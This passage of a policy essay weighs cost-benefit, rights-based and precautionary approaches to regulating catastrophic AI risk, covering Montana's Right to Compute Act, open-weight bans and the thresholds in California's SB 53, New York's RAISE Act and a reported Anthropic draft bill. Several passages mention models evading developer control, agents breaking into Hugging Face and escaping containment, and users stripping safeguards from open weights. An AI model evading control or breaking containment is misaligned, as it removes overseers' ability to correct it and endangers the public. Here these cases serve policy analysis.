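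Kelman concluded that an act can be right even if it fails a cost-benefit test, and wrong even if it passes. He wrote that we do not run cost-benefit analyses of free speech or trial by jury, and he thought the same reasoning lay behind the claim that workers have a right to a safe workplace. In his view, rights hold unless they conflict with other rights or duties. One of those duties is to make people better off, so costs and benefits are still part of the deliberation.

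He also objected to using wages in dangerous jobs to put a price on risk. People who take those jobs either have few choices or mind danger less than most, so their wages may understate what the rest of us would demand for the same risk.

The magazine that published the article printed several replies. In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, James DeLong, a lawyer at a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, complained that people who claim a right to safety talk as if safety were all or nothing. He compared two ways of cleaning a city's air. One keeps a single asthmatic from having to leave town but puts 1,000 workers out of work, while the other keeps 1,000 asthmatics in town but eliminates one job. Anyone who decides both cases by asking whether air or work has more "moral importance" ignores the numbers that make them different. DeLong also pointed out that one person's right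 imposes a duty on someone else, and he wanted advocates to name who would bear it.

The economist Robert Solow suggested that Kelman read "willingness to pay" as "willingness to sacrifice", since the point is what society gives up. He added that textbooks on the method already allow ethical principles to override its result. Three economists at the Federal Trade Commission replied that Kelman's examples were about private conscience, whereas regulators decide for other people. They also warned that refusing to calculate can lead to more deaths. If one safety rule costs $50 million per life saved and another costs $2 million, moving $100 million from the first to the second saves 48 more people. They also suspected that officials told to reflect on rights and duties would just follow their own preferences or a lobby's.

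The 1982 paper *Cost Benefit Analysis Environmentalism Rights* grants that the attack on utilitarianism is often sound, but denies that it refutes cost-benefit analysis in regulation. A method that is a bad guide to private morality may still be a good instruction to an agency, so critics would also have to examine the institutions that use it.

In his rejoinder, printed in the letters of Regulation's *The Morality of Cost-Benefit*, Kelman denied that he had attacked a straw man, pointing out that Reagan's new order told agencies to maximize net benefits. He also said that a right is stronger the more closely it is connected to human life, human dignity, or capacities such as reason. On that test, a resident's claim not to be killed is about as strong as a claim can be. A researcher's claim to publish her work is also good, but a company's claim to start selling a month earlier is weaker,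 however much the company would pay for it.

DeLong was right that the numbers matter once claims conflict, and Kelman had little reason to disagree, since he accepted that costs are part of moral deliberation. Neither dealt with the problem that AI policy raises most sharply. A developer who publishes a model creates a small chance that people will die, which is different from killing someone.

### A small chance of death

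In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how low the probability of a harm must be for someone to impose that risk without violating anyone's rights. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, concludes that no theory of rights he knows of answers this question.

Suppose a developer is about to publish a powerful model in a country of 300 million people, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will use it to kill 1 million of them. Each resident's chance of being killed this way is 1 in 3 million, and the developer has not asked any of them for consent.

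On the strictest view, my right not to be killed includes a right that you do nothing that might kill me. The developer would then violate 300 million people's rights by publishing. But as Hansson says, anyone who drives a car through a town would also violate people's rights, and a society that enforced this right could hardly function.

If instead only actual harm violates a right, the developer has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of wronging nobody, but we learn whether publication was permissible only after it is too late to prevent it. Hansson describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge, knowing that it has a 50 percent chance of collapsing under a heavy transport. The bridge holds. If only results count, she did nothing wrong, but nobody could have said beforehand what she ought to do.

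This view is also hard to apply when nobody can identify the victims. In one of Hansson's examples, 1,000 people are exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of leukaemia from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. About 15 fall ill, but about 10 of them would have fallen ill anyway, so about five people have been wronged and nobody will ever know which. Similarly, if an AI model made fraud or poisoning somewhat more common, nobody would know which cases it had caused.

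An obvious compromise is to permit any risk below a cut-off. Regulators often treat a risk of death below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1 million as too small to matter. The developer's 1 in 3 million is below both limits, yet the expected toll is 100 deaths. If 50 developers each published such a model in a year, every resident would face a combined risk of about 1 in 60,000, which exceeds the first limit even though no single developer did. Nozick objected more fundamentally that people in his tradition, who hold that stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, refuse to set a minimum harm and so have no principled place to set a minimum probability.

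Consent would solve the problem if people could give it. But if anyone could veto a risk, I could stop you from driving and you could stop me from heating my house with coal. Hansson calls the result a "society of stalemates". Some philosophers appeal instead to what people would agree to under fair conditions. What they would agree to depends on how cautious we imagine them to be, and Hansson sees no reason to expect cautious and daring people to agree.

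### Fair exchange

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving meets this condition because drivers endanger one another but all benefit from being able to travel.

The developer's case is harder because residents impose no comparable risk on the developer, and those who never use AI may get nothing in return. They resemble the neighbours of a polluting factory in another of Hansson's examples, who bear all the health risk and receive a small share of the profits. To satisfy Hansson, the developer would have to be part of a wider arrangement. For example, a law might require it to carry insurance for the damage its models do, or the models might make medicine cheaper for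 everyone.

This explains better than a cost-benefit total why the factory's neighbours have a grievance even when the country as a whole gains. It is less clear which benefits count, since almost any technology passes if general economic growth is enough, and almost none does if each person must gain from the particular model that endangers her. We also can't say whether an arrangement works to a resident's advantage without some idea of how likely it is to kill her.

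### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. They test principles by comparing individuals' complaints one person at a time, so many small complaints cannot be added together to outweigh a large one. They disagree about whether a person's complaint should rest on her prospects in advance or on what finally happens to someone.

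A resident who will never use the model faces, in advance, a 1 in 3 million chance of death, worth about $4 at $13 million per statistical life. (Contractualists need not accept pricing the risk, but dollar figures make the comparison easier to follow.) If a government ban would deprive each user of $20 worth of help, each user has a stronger complaint against the ban than the resident has against the release, so the developer may publish the model.

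We can also compare the outcomes for each person. Without a ban, someone may die, and no user loses anything close to that by doing without the model. If we knew that somebody would die, this comparison would clearly favor the ban. But it would also require us to stop building bridges, since large construction projects usually kill someone and no driver suffers nearly as much from a longer journey.

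Many who judge by outcomes reply that we should discount the dead person's complaint by the chance that anybody will be in a position to make it. This discount makes complaints against catastrophes oddly weak. The developer's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths. A second model might be almost certain to cause about 100 scattered deaths, for example through bad medical advice. Each resident's risk is 1 in 3 million in both cases, so someone who judges by prospects treats them alike. Someone who judges by outcomes and applies the discount leaves the complaint against the scattered deaths almost at full strength but cuts the complaint against the catastrophe to a ten-thousandth. That complaint would be just as weak if the disaster killed one person instead of a million, because the other 999,999 deaths add nothing when we compare complaints one at a time.

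That seems a poor basis for a policy on AI disasters. Judging by prospects does better, since a deadlier disaster raises everyone's risk. But it would also allow a lottery in which doctors pick one resident and kill him in an experiment that will save a hundred others. Before the draw, the lottery raises everyone's chance of survival, so nobody could complain, yet the man picked surely has a right not to be killed. Some contractualists answer that we must judge the killing itself, when everyone knows who the victim is. The developer is never in that position, because it never knows whom its model will kill.

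### When enough is at stake

Dworkin's exception for disasters is an example of threshold deontology. Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Threshold deontologists think that such acts can become permissible when enough is at stake. On this view, we may not kill an innocent person to save two others, but perhaps we may do so to save a city. Nozick left open whether even the strict rights he defended could be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

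The idea is simple when we know what will happen. Suppose a developer has a right to publish that the government may override only to save at least 1,000 lives a year. If publication would certainly kill 1 million people, the government may stop it. But if the disaster is only possible, the government has to compare the threshold with something, and the most natural candidate is the average number of lives that a restriction would save:

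*r* × *p* × *N* ≥ *T*

*T* is the threshold in lives, and the other letters mean the same as in the break-even formula (the share of the danger removed, the yearly chance of the disaster and the death toll). If the rule removes 10 percent of the danger and the disaster would kill 1 million people, the government may act once the yearly chance reaches 1 in 100.

The $500 million testing rule broke even at a probability of 1 in 2,600 for the same disaster, because it had to save only about 38 lives a year. Cost-benefit analysis in effect sets *T* at 38. Recognizing the developer's right raises *T* to 1,000, which makes the required probability 26 times higher, or 1 in 100. An official who could not tell whether the probability of disaster was above or below 1 in 2,600 will find it no easier to tell whether it is above or below 1 in 100.

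The same reasoning can favour the developer. Even if residents have a right not to be endangered, the developer may override that right if a medical model would save enough lives. Whether it may do so depends on how likely the model is to work.

A threshold deontologist could refuse to use averages. She might say that the government may override a right only if the disaster is more likely than not, so even a 1 in 10 chance of a million deaths would not be enough. Or she might say that any credible chance of a large enough disaster justifies overriding it. These rules lead to opposite conclusions about AI, and we cannot choose between them from the idea of a right alone.

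Critics have long complained that any threshold is arbitrary. They ask why the government should have to respect a right when 999 lives are at stake but not when 1,000 are. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander noticed that an official who is one life short of the threshold could make overriding the right permissible by putting one more person in danger.

Defenders can say that the boundary is vague, like the boundary of baldness, so no single life makes the difference. This explains why the line isn't sharp, but nobody has derived why it should fall around 1,000 rather than 10 or 100,000. Still, people draw such lines elsewhere. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person, and others have preferred five or a hundred. No one has proved any of these figures, yet few people conclude that courts should convict on the balance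 of probabilities. The objection seems to show that a threshold is a decision somebody should answer for, which is a reason to set it in public rather than to give up on thresholds.

### Must states protect people from AI?

Lawyers have to fit these ideas into existing texts. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's most extreme risks. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

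1. Human rights treaties protect the right to life, and this obliges states to guard people against threats to their lives as well as not to kill them.
2. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows the probability, but experts generally agree that it isn't zero.
3. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against irreversible harm, and that principle is part of general international law.
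4. States must therefore regulate AI now.

The first step has good support. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil rights, said that states must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private parties. The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar duty in a 2004 judgment against Turkey over a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip near Istanbul. The authorities had received an expert report about the danger two years before the explosion but failed to address the danger.

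The argument also has to extend that case a long way to cover AI. The Turkish authorities had a report about a known gas at a known site. For AI, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Their view that this could happen is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it is not an estimate of how likely it is. If any probability above zero were enough to require a ban, states would also have had to ban the particle accelerators that might have produced a strangelet.

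Step 3 is the most controversial, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires. Even if all four steps are sound, the conclusion is only that states must do something, which leaves open whether they should require tests, license developers or forbid the publication of some models. A government might claim to have met its duty by funding a small research institute.

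In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process generally does not oblige a state to protect people from private violence. An American who fears AI can therefore ask Congress for a law but probably can't make a federal judge order one, while an American developer who objects to a law can sue.

### Speech, property and the right to compute

Developers can invoke two main rights. The first is free speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court in Ohio held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that code also performs functions, which may give the government more reason to regulate it. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour, are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because no one reads them to learn what the developer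 thinks, although researchers study them and publish what they find.

Two recent cases raise related questions about AI and speech, but neither decides whether a government may stop someone from publishing model weights. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Character.AI sought speech protection for its chatbots' output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the state was forcing it to speak and taking its trade secrets.

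The second right is property. On 16 April 2025, Montana's governor signed a law that protects it together with free expression, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), state and local restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" if they infringe the rights to property and free expression. *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, in which the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for such laws, calls the act the first of its kind in the world.

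The law's definitions are broad. Computational resources include algorithms, software and machine learning. The government actions it covers include any "test" or "permit" that restricts the ordinary use of those resources, so a Montana version of the AI testing rule would probably have to meet the law's standard. The law binds Montana's state and local governments but does not apply to federal rules.

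Under its earlier title, the bill was to require "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The enacted law instead requires whoever deploys such a system to write a reasonable risk management policy afterward. An earlier text from the Montana Legislature recognized only compelling interests in public health or safety. The final text drops that limit and lists examples, including fraud and harmful deepfakes. The list doesn't include a catastrophe caused by a published model, but it is not exhaustive, and preventing mass deaths would surely count as an interest "of the highest order".

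The right may be weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, it protects only "lawful purposes". If a later statute banned publishing untested weights, the state could argue that publishing them was no longer a lawful purpose, and a court would have to decide whether that reasoning would leave the Act with no effect. Second, the Act is ordinary legislation, so a later legislature can amend it. Its sponsors tried to base it on the property and speech clauses of the Montana constitution, but judges ultimately decide what those clauses protect.

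Kelman's account of rights helps to distinguish between the people who might use the Act. A student who runs a model on her own computer to study it is exercising something close to the freedom of thought and expression that the legislators cited. A company that wants to open a data centre without a permit is defending an investment, but Montana applies the same test to it as to the student.

### Testing a ban on open weights

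Suppose a government forbids anyone to publish the weights of a very powerful model until an outside laboratory finds that they would give little help to someone planning a biological attack. The government says it is acting before publication because users who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places would apply a proportionality test to this rule. American courts would apply strict scrutiny if they decided that it restricted speech because of its content. The table shows how the questions line up:

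| Question | Proportionality test | Strict scrutiny | What the government must show about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the aim good enough? | Legitimate aim | Compelling interest | The danger is real |
| Does the rule help? | Suitability | Part of narrow tailoring | Open weights add to the danger |
| Would something milder do? | Necessity | Least restrictive means | Milder rules leave more of the danger |
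| Is the gain worth the loss? | Balancing | No separate stage | How likely and how large the disaster is |

The aim of preventing a biological attack easily passes either test. American judges also look for evidence that the problem exists, so a developer might argue that no one has carried out such an attack with an open model.

To pass the **suitability** stage, the rule must help reduce the danger. If equally capable weights are already available from another country, an attacker can download those, so the ban removes almost none of the danger and *r* in the formula is close to zero. This stage therefore requires evidence about the particular model and competing models.

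**Necessity.** The developer will propose milder rules, such as giving vetted researchers access to the weights, requiring developers to remove dangerous biology from the training data, or punishing anyone who publishes a model that later causes harm. Punishment is the weakest option, since it comes after the attack and no developer could pay damages for a million deaths. Vetted access is harder to dismiss. Suppose the ban removes 30 percent of the danger and vetted access removes 27 percent. Under a strict test, the ban is still necessary, because nothing milder achieves as much. But a judge who asks whether an alternative is *nearly* as good will strike down the ban.

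At the balancing stage, a court that uses proportionality can ask whether the last 3 percentage points are worth the extra restriction. If open weights create a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, the ban saves an average of three more lives a year than vetted access. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it saves an average of one more life about every 33 years. But the ban also prevents independent researchers from examining the model and small companies from building on it. Like the economists, the judge has no common scale for these losses and no agreed probability for the gain.

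American strict scrutiny has no such final stage. If a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, a judge is not supposed to ask whether that interest is worth the lost speech. In practice, judges face the hard questions earlier, when deciding whether the interest is compelling and the danger proven.

The burden of proof matters more than the number of stages. Under both tests, the developer must first show that the rule limits a right, and then the government must justify the limit. Montana's word "demonstrably" also suggests that the government must justify it. In 2011, when the US Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to children, it said that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Almost all the evidence about AI catastrophe is ambiguous, so a judge who followed that case closely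 would reject the ban even if the danger were real.

A government lawyer would cite a 2010 case in which the Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The Court accepted that on national security the government must often rely on informed judgment instead of concrete evidence. A rule about biological weapons looks more like that case than the one about video games, which may be why a careful legislature would describe it as a security measure. But speech has little protection if judges defer whenever officials mention security, so the government should at least have to show them the basis for its judgment.

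Judges who apply the proportionality test can also relax the burden. In 1989 the Canadian Supreme Court upheld Quebec's ban on advertising aimed at children, although the evidence of its effects on them was disputed. The court held that legislators may choose between conflicting findings when protecting a vulnerable group. A court that reasoned this way about the ban on open weights would ask only whether the government's estimate was reasonable, and would probably uphold it.

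If the government has done nothing and the residents sue, they, rather than the government, must show that the state knew or should have known of a serious danger to their lives. When the evidence is too thin to prove that the danger exists, a developer who challenges the ban under the strict American standard wins, while residents who sue a European state for failing to act lose, because in each case the side claiming there is a danger has to prove it.

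## Ways to decide when the sum cannot be completed

Courts deal with missing evidence by deciding who has to prove the danger. Agencies and legislatures can guard against the worst outcome, wait for better information, fix by law how large a harm must be before anyone has to act, or list a rule's effects side by side and explain their choice in writing. These four methods can work without a full set of prices and probabilities, but an official has to make some other judgment instead.

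The $500 million testing rule is a convenient test case for these methods. It cuts the risk of a disaster that would kill 1 million people by 10 percent. The rule at least breaks even if the yearly chance of that disaster is 1 in 2,600 or higher, but nobody knows whether it is.

### Precaution and the worst outcome

The precautionary principle, which Druzin and colleagues used in arguing that states must regulate AI, has more than twenty definitions, and Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, picks out three of increasing strictness:

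- **Weak.** In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. They did not say who has to prove what.
- **Strong.** In 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed the Wingspread Statement. They wanted precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, did not mention cost, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.
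- **Super-strong.** A 2002 version would forbid a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto points out that this is a higher standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Under the weak form, the agency can't shelve the testing rule just because experts disagree about the danger. But it still has to show that the rule is cost-effective, which Kaivanto takes to mean that benefits exceed costs, so it still needs the missing probability. Under the super-strong form, no developer could release a powerful model, because a laboratory that finds no danger still can't prove that none exists.

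Maximin is a more exact rule that does not use probabilities. The official identifies the worst credible outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the choice is between letting developers release models freely and banning release. The worst outcome of free release is a million deaths, and the worst outcome of a ban is that 5,000 people die waiting for delayed medical tools. Under maximin, the official would choose the ban, whether the chance of a million deaths is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion.

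Cass Sunstein, who opposes the strong precautionary principle, accepts maximin against some catastrophes. Roughly, he sets three conditions:

1. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The worst outcome of one option is much worse than the worst outcome of the other.
3. The safer option is not extraordinarily burdensome.

The testing rule meets the first condition, and it meets the third because it costs about $1.50 per American a year, but it fails the second. It removes only a tenth of the danger, so a million people could still die with the rule in force. The worst outcome with the rule is therefore the disaster plus a $500 million cost, which is slightly worse than the disaster alone. An official who follows strict maximin would reject the rule, along with any other costly safety measure that makes the worst disaster less likely without ruling it out or limiting the damage.

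Few people who recommend maximin for AI seem to want this result. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) responds to an argument from the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology that estimates of AI extinction are too unreliable for policy. He replies that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact numbers. He also cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent. On his account of maximin, a rule is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. That is sensible, but it gives the rule credit for lowering a probability, which maximin doesn't do.

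A method that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 fits Tokson's argument better. The official collects the probabilities that credible experts defend, calculates each option's expected result under the most pessimistic of them, and picks the option with the best result. Suppose the estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year. At 1 in 1,000, the expected yearly loss is $13 billion without the rule and $12.2 billion with it, including the cost of testing, so the official adopts the rule. If the highest credible estimate were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $1.3 billion without the rule and $1.67 billion with it, so the official would reject the rule. One expert's high estimate can therefore determine the decision, and the official has to judge which experts are credible.

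Tokson thinks rough estimates are possible. Forecasters can estimate the probability of each of the three stages from how often AI already outperforms people, how often systems have pursued the wrong goal, and how often humans have driven less capable species extinct, and then multiply the three probabilities. Estimates of 50, 20 and 10 percent give 1 percent. But if each figure is three times too high, the true answer is 27 times lower, about 0.04 percent. The precedents give forecasters a starting point but don't narrow the range much.

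### When the precaution is dangerous too

Sunstein objects to strong precaution mainly because it forbids every option. Regulation has its own risks, so a government that must avoid all risk can neither permit AI nor restrict it.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a similar objection. They argue that if democracies restrict AI research, authoritarian states will almost certainly continue it, so the long-run chance of a catastrophe may not fall. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They compare strict AI rules with the regulation of nuclear power, which they think made clean energy too expensive and led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

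If the worst outcome of a ban is a pandemic that an AI-designed vaccine would have stopped, then banning and not banning could each lead to a million deaths, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The official has to judge, at least roughly, which scenario is more probable. This objection is stronger against a ban than against a few weeks of testing, which would rarely affect whether a vaccine arrives in time.

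Industry groups in Europe have promoted an "innovation principle" since 2013 as a counterweight to precaution. It asks EU institutions to assess fully, and address, how any proposed rule would affect innovation. Critics see it as a way for lobbyists to neutralize the precautionary principle. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two are compatible, because both require regulators to count the cost of two mistakes, blocking a harmless technology and permitting a harmful one. In simplified form, the decision depends on a ratio:

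*R* = (chance it is harmless × cost of blocking it) / (chance it is harmful × cost of permitting it)

The regulator should block the technology when *R* is very low and permit it when *R* is very high. In between, Kaivanto recommends an "amber light", which means waiting and monitoring. Suppose blocking a harmless model costs $2 billion and permitting a harmful one costs $13 trillion, the monetary value of a million deaths. *R* is then about 1.5 if 1 model in 10,000 is harmful, and about 0.15 if 1 in 1,000 is.

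Whether 0.15 is low enough to block the model depends partly on how well scientists can tell harmful models from harmless ones. If they can't tell at all, or the public doesn't believe them, there is no amber range, and the regulator should block the model if *R* is below 1 and permit it if *R* is above 1. People who disagree about the costs will then demand opposite decisions.

Kaivanto's argument works because the weak forms allow tradeoffs. It can't reconcile someone who holds that no amount of innovation could justify any risk to life with someone who holds that no speculative harm could justify any delay, because neither position is a weak form. The argument also shows only that both camps can use the same calculation, not that anyone can complete it, since *R* contains a probability and two costs that must be estimated. Kaivanto doubts that regulators can do this for general-purpose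 AI models. Some regulators run "sandboxes", supervised trials that keep the cost of a mistake small by limiting the duration and the number of users. Britain's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices in 2024. Kaivanto considers sandboxes suitable for particular products but not for general-purpose models, which have so many possible uses that nobody can credibly estimate what a mistake would cost.

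### What waiting is worth

A company that owns the right to drill for oil can wait to see whether the price rises. Economists call this a real option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. The right has value because the company can use what it learns in the meantime. To use this idea to decide when to adopt a rule, an official needs to know what people could learn by waiting, how soon they could learn it, and how hard each choice would be to undo.

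Suppose the testing rule can start this year or next, and only these two years matter. The yearly chance of disaster is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and this year both look equally likely. Researchers will know which is right by next year. If the danger is high, the rule brings $1.3 billion a year in benefits, for a net gain of $800 million. If the danger is low, it brings $13 million, for a net loss of $487 million.

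An agency that adopts the rule for both years gains $1.6 billion if the danger is high and loses $974 million if it is low, for an average gain of $313 million. An agency that waits and adopts the rule only if the danger proves high has an even chance of gaining $800 million or nothing, for an average gain of $400 million. Waiting is worth $87 million more because the agency never pays for tests that turn out to be unnecessary.

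Now suppose that developers publish their models' weights this year and nobody can recall the copies. A rule that starts next year will apply only to later models, so it will do a quarter as much good. Even if the danger is high, that is $325 million a year, less than the rule costs. The agency that waited will not adopt it, and waiting is worth nothing. The table also includes an agency that adopts the rule now and repeals it next year if the danger proves low:

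| Choice this year | Average gain if a late rule works fully | Average gain if a late rule does a quarter as much good |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt for both years | $313 million | $313 million |
| Adopt, repeal if the danger is low | $557 million | $557 million |
| Wait, adopt if the danger is high | $400 million | 0 |

In this example, waiting is better than adopting a permanent rule now only if the rule would keep at least 87 percent of its effect when adopted late. Waiting is never better than adopting a rule that the agency can easily repeal. Anyone arguing for delay therefore has to show that the rule would be hard to undo and that the harm would not be hard to undo.

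In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) uses real options to argue against passing AI bills. He thinks the best response to the common worry that technology moves faster than the law is often to wait and see where problems arise, because a government that acts early may lock in the wrong rules. He adds that waiting doesn't leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, besides consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts.

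His argument is reasonable for harms that officials can observe and then correct, such as a misleading chatbot. For existential risks, he says only that "detection is more important than prevention", and that rules on speculative risks should be federal. Detection helps if somebody can still act on what is found. It also requires people to look for the danger, and the testing rule would provide for that.

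The assumption that researchers will know the answer by next year also matters a lot. A year without a disaster would teach them almost nothing, since even at the higher estimate such a year is 99.9 percent likely. Someone who began with equal confidence in both estimates would end such a year 49.98 percent confident in the higher one. Better information would have to come from tests and reports of smaller incidents. If the rule is the only way to get that information, an agency that waits will have to make the same guess next year. Adopting the rule then would bring an average gain of $157 million, half the gain from adopting it now for both years.

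Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also treat regulation as an investment with options attached, but they draw a different conclusion. They include options to expand, revise or abandon a rule as well as to delay it. Because AI might do near-existential harm, they think policymakers should err on the side of caution, monitor whether the rules work, and reopen decisions when new evidence arrives. This approach is close to the second row of the table, and it depends on the government actually revising its rules.

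Winter and Bullock doubt that governments do this easily. They describe regulatory regimes as "sticky" and give the example of a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They therefore agree with Rinehart that governments should avoid overregulating AI now. But they say that it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. A government that has done none of this can't regulate competently when the danger becomes clear.

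In the example, an agency can gain the $400 million from waiting only if it is ready to start testing next year. If it first has to spend two years hiring engineers, waiting is worth nothing. If it could be ready by spending $50 million now, waiting would still be worth $350 million, more than a permanent rule would be. Rinehart's post leaves out the preparation needed to keep the option open.

Winter and Bullock go further, saying that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on preparing. They argue that even if 95 percent of such spending were likely to be wasted, a 5 percent chance of some improvement would justify it many times over. This follows only if the improvement is large enough, and they have no better estimate of its size than anyone else. Their case for hiring experts and building test laboratories is strong without this argument.

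The method's main weakness is that a full calculation needs the same probabilities as cost-benefit analysis. An official who uses it without numbers must still ask which mistake they could correct.

### Thresholds that legislatures set

A legislature can decide in advance how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. It sets a numerical threshold and lists the dangers covered, and officials or companies check whether a case qualifies. If it does, a duty or a power applies. Nobody has to compare the harm with the cost of preventing it, because the legislature made that judgment when it passed the law.

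California did this in SB 53, which became law in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a powerful model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
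- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York adopted the same definition in the amended RAISE Act, its law on the same subject. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The bill text from the New York State Senate also excludes a fall in share value from property damage.

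In both states, the figures mainly determine what developers have to write about. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, whether or not its models pose any. It must also follow that plan and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. Neither definition gives officials the power to block a dangerous model. New York forbids large developers from operating there without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details.

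Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Some of these fall far below the threshold, such as a developer losing control of a model and one person suffering a bodily injury.

A draft federal bill would give almost the same figures a much more powerful role, as the threshold for blocking an AI model. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing the draft to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays the report, the government could stop a company from releasing or using a model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. Only the Department of Commerce could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal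 judge in Washington. By early November the draft was still private and one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Draft federal bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, excluding share prices | More than $1 billion |
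| Dangers covered | Four kinds of weapon, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control | Same as California | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Main use of the figures | Define the risks that developers must assess and disclose | Same as California | Limit when a judge can halt a model |

A high threshold does less harm in a disclosure law than in a law about emergency powers. If California's figure is too high, developers will leave some serious risks out of their published plans. If the federal figure is too high, a judge may be unable to stop a model that could kill 40 people.

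*Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (Mother Jones, 2026) makes this criticism and adds that the draft doesn't cover AI-powered fraud. The article goes too far in concluding that the government couldn't regulate models below the threshold at all. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says companies would remain liable for smaller harms and the government would keep its other tools. He also says that Anthropic took the threshold from California law and that it is probably time to reconsider it. His statement appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a critical post by the blogger thezvi.

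The post by thezvi is only partly right that the thresholds would not have triggered anything after the Hugging Face break-in, which caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. It says any reasonable person would want such an incident reported, and according to Cimino, the draft separately requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The power to halt a model also depends on the risk of a large harm, which need not have happened yet. Commerce could argue that agents capable of breaking into Hugging Face might soon do something far worse. It would then have to convince a judge that the danger was imminent, and the incident alone might not be enough.

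For this reason thezvi wants the government to be able to halt a model first and argue about it later. Real options analysis gives some support to that proposal, since a developer can resume sales after a mistaken suspension but may be unable to retrieve an escaped model. But thezvi acknowledges that a power to suspend models without a judge is easy to abuse. CNA notes that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

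Nobody seems to have derived the number 50. An earlier version of SB 53 used more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's legislature first approved a threshold of 100 or more (*As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature*). A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, largely follows the states' definition (FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the texts in detail). The figures may be spreading because legislators prefer a number that others have already accepted. The casualty and dollar parts of the threshold don't match either. At $13 million per statistical life, 51 deaths are valued at $663 million, well under $1 billion, and 51 serious injuries at even less.

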